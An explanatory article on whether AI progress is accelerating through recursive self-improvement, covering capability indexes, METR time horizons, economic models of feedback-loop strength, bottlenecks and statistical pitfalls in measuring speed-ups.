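# Is technological progress speeding up? Feedback loops between automation, sensing, data and AI

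## What it means for progress to compress in time

Technological progress compresses in time when advances of a given size take less and less time to arrive. People have claimed for decades that this is happening to technology in general, and today they often say it about artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which better machines produce data, code, experiments and money, which developers use to build still better machines.

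The claim that progress is compressing in time has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, each generation of machines shortens the time to the next. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez gives a current version in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). In her version, if Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, hands much of its coding and experimenting to its own AI, the next model arrives sooner and takes over more of the work, so its successor arrives sooner still. The weak form is only that development cycles in AI and robotics are shorter than they were. A development cycle is the time from starting work on a version to releasing it, or the time between two releases. A company can shorten its cycles by hiring, buying more computers or releasing smaller updates. None of these requires help from machines or implies that next year's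 cycles will be shorter again.

The strong form goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a singularity to this paper. Other writers have since extended the claim to technology as a whole, among them Ray Kurzweil with his charts of ever more closely spaced milestones. But Good's premises are about the machines' ability, and they don't establish that progress would speed up. If each improvement is harder to find than the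 one before, cleverer designers might still need just as long for every generation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) press this objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that diminishing returns or a shortage of some necessary input could prevent the explosion even after machines have learned to design machines.

### A high rate, a rising rate and a shorter cycle

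"Speeding up" can mean that progress is fast, that it is getting faster, or that new versions come out more often. The table shows a robot's parcel-sorting rate over three years in three invented cases, with the first version's hourly rate set to 1.

| Case | Releases per year | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Doubling time shrinks from 12 months to 6, then to 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 |
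| Released twice as often, with half the gain each time | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A robot that doubles its output every year would sort 1,024 times as many parcels after ten years, but its progress is fast without accelerating, because its doubling time never changes. In the middle row, progress does accelerate, with one doubling in the first year, two in the second and three in the third. In the bottom row, the developers have halved their release cycle, and each release multiplies output by about 1.41 (half a doubling, since 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2). Customers see twice as many launches, but output at the end of each year is the same as it would be with annual releases. A shorter cycle produces acceleration only if the gain per release shrinks by less than the interval does. Acceleration does not require a shorter cycle either, since the middle row has one release a year throughout.

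The word "exponential" causes a lot of confusion because whether exponential growth looks like acceleration depends on the scale. A count of parcels that starts at 1 and doubles every year grows exponentially, adding 1 parcel in the first year and 4 in the third. On a logarithmic chart, which gives every doubling the same height, that growth is a straight line, as Lee (2026) notes about the best-known chart of AI progress in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. A claim of acceleration therefore means little without a stated scale. For quantities that grow by multiplication, the sensible test is the doubling time, which stays constant under steady exponential growth and shortens under acceleration.

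*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tests the distinction statistically. Epoch fitted eight curves to the same histories of model performance and compared how well each predicted data not used in the fit. The simplest was a straight line, $y = a + bt$, which represents a constant rate of progress. At the other extreme was a hyperbola, $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$, which goes to infinity at a finite date $t_0$. Epoch also repeated the comparison with values filled in for the days between record-setting releases, because a cluster of releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

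A recent claim about Anthropic belongs with the middle row of the table because it describes acceleration on a stated scale. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that benchmark scores of the company's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This estimate doesn't identify the cause of the faster growth, which could be more chips, more staff, a new training method or a feedback loop.

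### The general loop and its four versions

In a feedback loop, what a system produces is used to improve it. The loop people have in mind for AI and robotics starts with machines doing work, such as moving goods, writing programs or mixing chemicals. Sensors and logs record what the machines did and how it turned out. Developers use these records to train a model, adjusting the numbers inside a program until its outputs fit the data better. The better model can automate work that couldn't be automated before. That work produces more records, more income and, if it is research, more findings, which are all used in the next round.

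Most technologies arguably have such feedback loops, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, and AI has had them for a long time. Whether a loop speeds up progress depends on how much each turn adds compared with how much harder the next improvement has become. Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that progress is fast, that it is accelerating, and that a feedback loop is the reason. A chart of model performance can provide evidence of speed and acceleration, but showing that a loop is responsible requires tracing how much of the improvement came from the machines' own output.

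The loop has four main versions. In AI research, models help to write the code and run the experiments that produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues describe this version as a two-step loop in which human researchers and AI capabilities together improve training methods, and better methods raise AI capabilities for a given amount of computing. In robotics, the loop uses deployment data, meaning recordings of a robot's sensors, actions and failures while it does real work. In an automated laboratory, a model chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the result informs the choice of the next one. In the fourth version, AI products bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing to train better products. This money can also support the other three versions by buying data and equipment.

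### Putting models on a common scale

To tell whether progress is speeding up or just fast, researchers need a measure that stays the same for years, and such measures have been hard to find in AI. The standard measure is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers mostly apply benchmarks to frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. They also track training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is an input and doesn't measure ability, because methods also improve. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, measures that improvement. By one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

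A benchmark saturates when the best systems score near its maximum. It then no longer tells them apart, and someone writes a harder test whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the result as a row of short lines with no way to join them. A test can also be too hard to tell weak systems apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while two much later models would both ace WinoGrande, an easy older test, so neither test would show the difference within its pair.

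#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and estimating every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty at the same time. The result underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As Epoch AI explained when introducing the index, a model counts as able if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if able models do badly on it. Each estimate depends on the other, but both can be determined because the tests overlap in which models took them. If models A and B both took one test, and B and C both took another, A and C can be compared through B even though they have no test in common.

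The formula behind it is an S-shaped curve that psychologists first developed for school examinations:

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$ (its ECI), $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how abruptly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model that moves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain in ability would therefore look like much faster progress to someone who tracked only ARC-AGI.

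The original paper fitted the curve by least squares. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in 2025, at 150, so an ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with others. A ten-point gain is intended to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. A steady climb in points therefore represents a constant rate of progress, and a steepening climb represents acceleration. Old values can shift slightly when new results come in, because every update refits the model to the whole table.

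The biggest simplification is using one number to represent everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't accurate, and their prediction errors show where it fails. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several scored lower than predicted on a benchmark that involves images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on the image benchmark. Developers can also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which inflates the index. Still, the single number was a good predictor of scores on most benchmarks with enough data, which is some reason to take the trend seriously as a summary of what benchmarks test.

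#### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses a more familiar unit, human working time. The team at METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs about thirty times faster takes eight hours. Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours in total on timed attempts at most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times, though the researchers estimated it for 21 tasks without timed attempts.

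Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. To those results they fitted another S-shaped curve:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\,\beta\big)$$

In this formula, $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $\beta$ sets the steepness, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the ECI. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, had one of about 110 minutes. The method is closely related to the ECI. The main difference is that it measures a task's difficulty by how long humans take instead of estimating it from the models' own scores.

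A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long an AI system can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. The human times come from people new to the problem, who can be much slower than those who know it well. When Kwa and colleagues tested repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

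Errors in the human times don't affect the doubling time if they are uniform. If every human time were three times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than the horizon of any one model. But an error that varies with task length can change the doubling time, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found one in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, and found that the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model line improving at a steady pace would have a shorter doubling time in the flat range, even though its underlying progress had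 not sped up.

The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that estimated ability tracks the logarithm of the time horizon with an $R^2$ of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). When the ECI launched, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. By that conversion, a steady gain of ten points a year would mean the horizon doubles every six months. The agreement is only partly independent confirmation, because both measures rely on tasks with answers a computer can check.

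Estimating a time horizon also requires tasks that the model fails, because these fix the upper end of the curve. METR had raised its count of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but this soon proved too few. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval that Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update of 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

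## When a feedback loop speeds progress up and when it fades

Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions this older feedback loop alongside the one in AI. The loop didn't make chip progress keep accelerating, because further improvements took more and more research. Economists have a simple equation for comparing a loop's gains with this growing difficulty.

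### Ideas that get harder to find

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and apply it to algorithmic efficiency, $A$. In its usual form, the yearly improvement in efficiency, $\dot{A}$, is

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here $L$ is the amount of research labour. The exponent $\lambda$ is 1 if doubling the staff doubles the yearly improvement, and lower if the extra people partly repeat each other's work. The exponent $\phi$ measures how past progress affects new progress. Both exponents are elasticities, meaning that each gives the percentage change in an output caused by a one-percent change in one input while the others stay fixed.

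Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate, $L^{\lambda} A^{\phi-1}$. Suppose $\phi$ is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays constant. Once $A$ has quadrupled, they add twice as much efficiency per year as they did at the start, but to a base four times as large, so the growth rate has halved. Cunningham and colleagues note that the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth there has required ever more research.

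The table shows the growth rate after $A$ rises tenfold while outside inputs such as staff stay fixed. That rate depends on the total elasticity, which is the percentage rise in yearly improvement when $A$ rises by 1%, counting every path by which $A$ feeds back into research. Jones's model has only one such path, so its total elasticity is $\phi$.

| Total elasticity | Growth rate after $A$ rises tenfold | Doubling time, if it began at 12 months |
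|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 times the original | 38 months |
| 1 | unchanged | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 3.2 times the original | 3.8 months |

Progress fades if the elasticity is below 1 and is steadily exponential if it is exactly 1. Above 1, progress shows self-sustaining acceleration, meaning it keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs. If the elasticity in the bottom row stayed at 1.5, $A$ would reach infinity in just under three years, which is a good reason to expect that no such elasticity lasts.

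### Putting AI on the research staff

Jones's model has no machines that do research. Cunningham and colleagues add them through what they call the core feedback loop, in which more efficient algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps improve the algorithms.

To estimate how strong it is, they combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing for experiments into a single quantity, research effort $R$, which takes the place of $L$ in the equation. Now follow a 1% rise in efficiency round the loop. It raises capability by $\kappa$ percent. Each 1% of capability raises research effort by $\rho$ percent, and each 1% of research effort raises the yearly improvement by $\lambda$ percent. The whole trip therefore adds $\lambda\rho\kappa$ to the total elasticity, and acceleration is self-sustaining if

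$$\phi + \lambda\rho\kappa > 1$$

If $\phi$ is below 1, moving it to the other side and dividing gives a more useful version:

$$\text{loop strength} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} \times \rho \times \kappa > 1$$

The fraction is the return to research, which is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if research effort rises by 1% and stays there. It already includes diminishing returns. The other factors are how strongly research effort responds to capability ($\rho$) and how strongly capability responds to efficiency ($\kappa$).

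Loop strength differs from total elasticity, although one exceeds 1 exactly when the other does. For instance, with $\phi$ at 0.5 and a loop strength of 0.6, the total elasticity is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The table above uses total elasticity, not loop strength.

### A rough estimate for today

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort are both tripling every year, so the return to research, which is the ratio of the two growth rates, is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. They use 6.5 for capability's response to efficiency, which is the slope of a line fitted to ECI scores against the natural logarithm of training compute. At that slope, ten times the compute raises a model's ECI by about 15 points, and they assume that ten times the algorithmic efficiency would do the same.

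The remaining factor, $\rho$, is how strongly research effort responds to capability. They have almost no evidence about it, so they work out how large it would have to be. The product 1 × $\rho$ × 6.5 exceeds 1 if $\rho$ exceeds about 0.15. Because they define capability as the exponential of the ECI, one extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if that upgrade had made its research 15% more productive.

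They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or roughly 9% per point. The loop strength is then 0.09 × 6.5, a little under 0.6.

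Every number in this calculation is uncertain, and the errors run in both directions. The fourfold uplift comes from engineers' reports about themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, but research effort includes computing too. On the other hand, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the entire gain had come with the last eight points, the figure for those points would be 17%, above the threshold.

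Another way to estimate $\rho$ suggests a lower value. Cunningham and colleagues show that if companies spend their research budgets efficiently, $\rho$ equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of how well quality substitutes for quantity. They put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3, based on work by Villalobos and Atkinson in 2023. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend half their research budgets on running AI to reach the threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low.

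A different estimate of the return to research could by itself change whether the loop speeds progress up or fades. One estimate the paper cites has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. Using it would raise the return to about 2.1 and the loop strength to about 1.2. But research effort may also be growing much faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grows faster while efficiency doesn't, the return is lower. Calculating the return as a ratio of growth rates is also exact only while efficiency grows at a steady rate, so the result would become unreliable just as a loop began to speed progress up.

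The figure of 6.5 depends on better algorithms being interchangeable with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, new algorithms are no help until someone builds computers big enough to exploit them, and the loop stalls if compute stops growing. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected compute to keep growing, and might have found others if it had not.

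The estimate is decent evidence against a loop that was far above the threshold throughout the past two years, but much weaker evidence about where the loop stands now.

### Faster without being self-sustaining

A loop strength below 1 can still make progress much faster. Suppose a company increases its research effort by 1% through hiring. With a return to research of 1, efficiency eventually rises by 1%. This makes the AI better, which raises research effort by a further 0.585% (0.09 × 6.5), which in turn leads to a gain of 0.34%, and so on. The gains add up to about 2.4%.

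The same multiplier applies to growth rates. In the long run, efficiency grows at the return to research, $r$, times the growth rate of research effort. That effort grows partly because people supply more staff and computing, at a rate $g_H$, and partly because AI improves:

$$g_A = r\,g_R, \qquad g_R = g_H + \rho\kappa\,g_A \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_A = \frac{r\,g_H}{1 - \text{loop strength}}$$

The loop therefore multiplies long-run growth by 1/(1 − loop strength), or about 2.4 here. This figure is calculated from the model, not measured, and assumes that other research inputs keep growing at a steady rate and training compute stays constant. If training compute also grew, progress would be faster.

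In a field where efficiency would triple every year without the loop, doubling every 7.6 months, the loop would eventually cut the doubling time to about 3.1 months. Measurements taken during the change would show real acceleration caused by the loop. But the doubling time would then settle at its new value, and if staff and computing stopped growing, progress would slow again.

A measured acceleration, such as the one METR estimated for Anthropic's models, therefore doesn't show that a loop has become self-sustaining. The multiplier grows without a sudden jump as loop strength approaches the threshold of 1. It is 5 at a strength of 0.8 and 10 at 0.9, so a loop just below 1 could be hard to distinguish from one just above it for several years.

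### If AI did all the research

The most detailed argument that the condition can be met is about a future in which AI does all the work of improving AI software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates it with AI researchers who each write one paper a month and run on a fixed stock of chips. The chips can run one researcher at first, and each doubling of efficiency lets them run twice as many. The first doubling takes two papers. If the next two take six and eighteen papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. If the next two take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Research still gets harder in this second case, but the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling, and in theory efficiency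 becomes infinite after eight months.

Whether the feedback loop speeds progress up depends on how many times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. An explosion requires more than one doubling. Forethought first estimates the number at 1 to 4, using data from image recognition and other fields plus a rough allowance for improvements that efficiency figures miss. Because those data come from years when computing was growing quickly, Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware.

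This analysis disagrees less with Cunningham and colleagues than its greater optimism about the loop suggests. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce. The response of research effort to capability, multiplied by the response of capability to efficiency, is then 1, so the loop strength equals the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues assume a return of 1, which is within Forethought's range and exactly on the borderline between speeding up and fading. Most of the gap between 0.6 and 1 exists because AI still does only part of the work.

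Progress could be dramatic even if the feedback loop fades. In Forethought's example with a return of 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

Elasticities change as AI improves. The usual reason to expect them to fall is a bottleneck, which is an input that research can't do without and that grows more slowly than the other inputs.

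Human judgement about which ideas are worth trying may limit the feedback loop. In many models, enough mediocre AI researchers can match a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that this is implausible, because it implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from AI's output on those tasks for a given amount of computing. More efficient AI increases that output, but if no AI can do a necessary task, running more copies doesn't help.

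METR has some evidence of this from an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Extra spending on human researchers kept producing speed-ups for much longer, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1%. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, so they are weak evidence of how far other systems would get.

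Computing for experiments is another possible bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a thousand new AI researchers have to wait for the same chips, they may achieve little. Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. But researchers may also have been finding the easy improvements each time computing grew, and they could not keep doing that if hardware stayed fixed. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour substitutes for computing, but their results were inconclusive.

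Researchers disagree about data as well. Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, which would make good data a limit on the loop. An earlier analysis by Ho and colleagues suggests that most algorithmic progress helps developers get more out of the data they already have, in which case data should not limit the loop. AI systems might also learn to generate some of the training data.

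Even with enough computing and data, AI may speed up only one component of the process. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, making the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that step became free, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration until the unimproved step makes up nearly the whole cost. A component can also reach a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can yield at most a twofold gain.

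They expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and least with work that takes many, such as designing a new kind of model. Fast progress on work that is easy to check is therefore weak evidence about how long the acceleration will last.

#### Acceleration in narrow skills

The core loop requires only that AI get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which helps with work in the rest of the economy. Narrow capability could accelerate on its own. AI would then improve rapidly at coding, mathematics and tuning training programs, but at the old pace at work that is harder to check or for which there is less data.

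Broad capability accelerates only if better algorithms keep raising it at least nearly as much as before. Gains in AI research might soon lead to broader gains, since an AI system searching for better algorithms could find one that learns from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field. Still, a self-sustaining loop in AI research wouldn't by itself imply faster economic growth.

### When better AI pays for more computing

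The estimate of 0.6 treats computing and data as outside inputs, but better AI earns money that buys more of both. When a model includes these purchases, some of the growth previously attributed to outside inputs becomes part of the loop.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration in algorithmic efficiency is self-sustaining in this larger system if three quantities add up to more than 1: the strength of the core loop, the amount by which better AI raises its own capability by funding training compute and data, and the amount by which it speeds up research by funding experiments and more AI researchers. With a core loop at 0.6, the last two, the economic loops, would have to add more than 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate them, partly because doing so requires five more elasticities and partly because they expect these loops to be slower.

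In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate the larger system. In their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change that result if automation advances fast enough. Davidson is also an author of the Forethought analysis, and Halperin of the paper with Cunningham, and the models have a lot in common. They differ mainly in their starting point. Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research and ask what would follow, while Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is with today's partial automation. The six-year figure is therefore no reason to think that the six years have already started.

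### How the length of a cycle limits the pace

The equations so far let an improvement feed back into research immediately. In practice, developers first have to test it, build it into a new model, train that model and start using it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay, and describes the loop with a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

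$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The gain $a$ measures how strongly better AI could raise later research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, and $\sigma$ measures how quickly research gets harder as AI improves. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, and the effect fades if it is below 1. Like loop strength, $\mathcal{R}$ compares feedback with diminishing returns. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently reached a closely related threshold.

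In the basic model, adding researchers or chips speeds up progress without changing $\mathcal{R}$, because the gains and the harder problems that follow both arrive sooner. Progress can therefore be fast even when $\mathcal{R}$ is below 1, and it can be slow at first when $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1.

The delay $\tau$ between an improvement in AI and its effect on later research limits how fast gains can compound. However much research a company does, a small lead in capability can grow by at most a factor of $\mathcal{R}$ in each cycle of length $\tau$, which is a rate of $\ln\mathcal{R}/\tau$. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.5, a lead can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year with a six-month cycle, or about fivefold with a three-month cycle. Releasing smaller updates more often doesn't by itself shorten the cycle.

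Long training runs could therefore slow even a strong loop. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion but not prevent it, because developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could allow a run that is three times shorter but still uses ten times as much effective computing. This works only while efficiency keeps improving. In Burtsev's model, if the set of ideas is fixed, research gets harder until $\mathcal{R}$ falls back below 1. A new kind of model or training method could start another episode.

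In his simulations, even weak feedback speeds up progress. Without feedback, the simulated AI takes 96 years to reach a level he uses to represent superintelligence. With feedback that keeps $\mathcal{R}$ below 1 throughout, it takes 74 years. If $\mathcal{R}$ rises slightly above 1 for a while, it takes 25 years. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different outcomes, so none of these figures is a forecast.

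Several companies can form a self-amplifying loop together even when none of them has one alone. If two identical laboratories each have an $\mathcal{R}$ of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published papers, shared software and departing staff, their joint $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.1. An estimate based on one company's own productivity, such as the survey of Anthropic's engineers, would miss the gains from other companies.

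## How measurements of speed can mislead

Any estimate of how strong a feedback loop is depends on growth rates, such as how fast algorithmic efficiency or research effort is rising. But a growth rate can appear to rise when nothing has sped up, because of the scale a researcher picks, the cases a survey leaves out, or the date a company publishes a model. The same choices can also hide a real acceleration.

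### The choice of scale

Suppose a program that reads invoices gets 40% of them wrong in its first year, then 20%, 10% and 5% in the next three. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, 90% and 95%, so progress appears to slow, with yearly gains of 20, 10 and 5 points. But the error rate halves every year, so progress is constant by that measure. Progress accelerates for someone who needs twenty invoices in a row to be right, because the chance of a perfect run rises from almost zero to 1%, 12% and 36% if errors are independent.

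All three descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on the use. For a firm that pays a clerk to fix each bad invoice, each improvement saves less than the last, so the slowdown is real.

Plotting scores on a different scale can't recover information that a test no longer provides. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was once a standard benchmark for language models. According to Lee, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. This limit can make progress seem to have nearly stopped. Scores since 2024 are so close together that the differences could be noise on any scale.

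The ECI avoids such ceilings, but it has no natural unit, because the gaps between models depend on the S-shaped curve used to fit their benchmark scores. If three models released a year apart have ECIs of 130, 140 and 150, progress looks steady. Another index might keep them in the same order but give them 130, 137 and 150, which looks like acceleration. If a slightly different curve fits the benchmark scores about equally well, the scores can't show which index is right. A faster rise in the ECI is some evidence of acceleration, but it needs support from a measure whose unit doesn't depend on the models or the tests.

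Human working time is such a unit. An hour is the same length now as it was in 2019, and any task a person can do can be measured in hours, which Second Thoughts considers the method's great benefit. Money, corrected for inflation, works in a similar way, for example as the cost of getting a fixed piece of work done to a fixed standard. Claims in hours or dollars are also easier to check against experience than claims in index points.

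Even with a natural unit, progress can be measured in differences or ratios. Lee points out that METR's estimate of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier. That upgrade added as many hours as all the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-5.2, but it was just one of about fourteen doublings since GPT-2's horizon of two seconds. Few people would say that AI improved as much in those two months as in the six years before, which is a good reason to count doublings here. It is also a reason not to assume that a model with twice the horizon has twice the ability.

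### Benchmarks that have not saturated yet

Second Thoughts observes that benchmarks have begun to saturate very quickly in recent years. People often take this as a sign of acceleration, but it is easy to misread because nobody knows yet how long the newest unsaturated benchmarks will last.

Suppose researchers launch seven benchmarks at the end of every year. One takes a year to saturate, another takes two, and so on up to seven, so the mean is always four years and saturation is not speeding up. At the end of 2026, someone averages the times for the benchmarks that have already saturated.

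| Launched at the end of | Lives of those that have saturated | Mean of those lives | Not yet saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 to 7 years | 4 years | 0 of 7 |
| 2022 | 1 to 4 years | 2.5 years | 3 of 7 |
| 2024 | 1 and 2 years | 1.5 years | 5 of 7 |

The survey finds that how long benchmarks last has fallen by more than half in five years. This fall is entirely an artefact, because a benchmark from 2024 can only be in the survey if it lasted two years or less. Studying only those people born in 2000 who have already died would, in the same way, wrongly suggest that nobody born that year lives past 26.

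Statisticians deal with this by survival analysis, which they use in medical studies that end while many patients are still alive. Instead of averaging finished lives, they ask at each age what share of the cases still running came to an end. If $n_i$ benchmarks reach their $i$-th year under observation and $d_i$ of them saturate in it, the share that survives beyond year $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

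In the example, 3 of the 21 benchmarks saturate in their first year and 3 of the remaining 18 in their second. The five unsaturated benchmarks from 2024 then leave the count because there is no data yet for their third year, but their first two years still count. In the third year 2 of 10 saturate, and in the fourth 2 of 8. The three survivors from 2022 then leave, and the last three benchmarks saturate one a year. Multiplying together the fractions that survive each year gives surviving shares of 6/7, 5/7, 4/7 and so on down to zero. Adding these to the 1 at the start gives a mean life of exactly four years.

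Pooling the launch years like this assumes that benchmarks from different years saturate equally fast, which is the point in dispute. A test for compression has to compare benchmarks from different launch years at the same age. In every row of the table, two of the seven benchmarks saturated within two years, so there is no compression. If five of the seven from 2024 had already saturated, that would be evidence of compression. The comparison is misleading if people stop testing models on some benchmarks for reasons related to how long those benchmarks would have lasted, for instance because they were too hard to be interesting.

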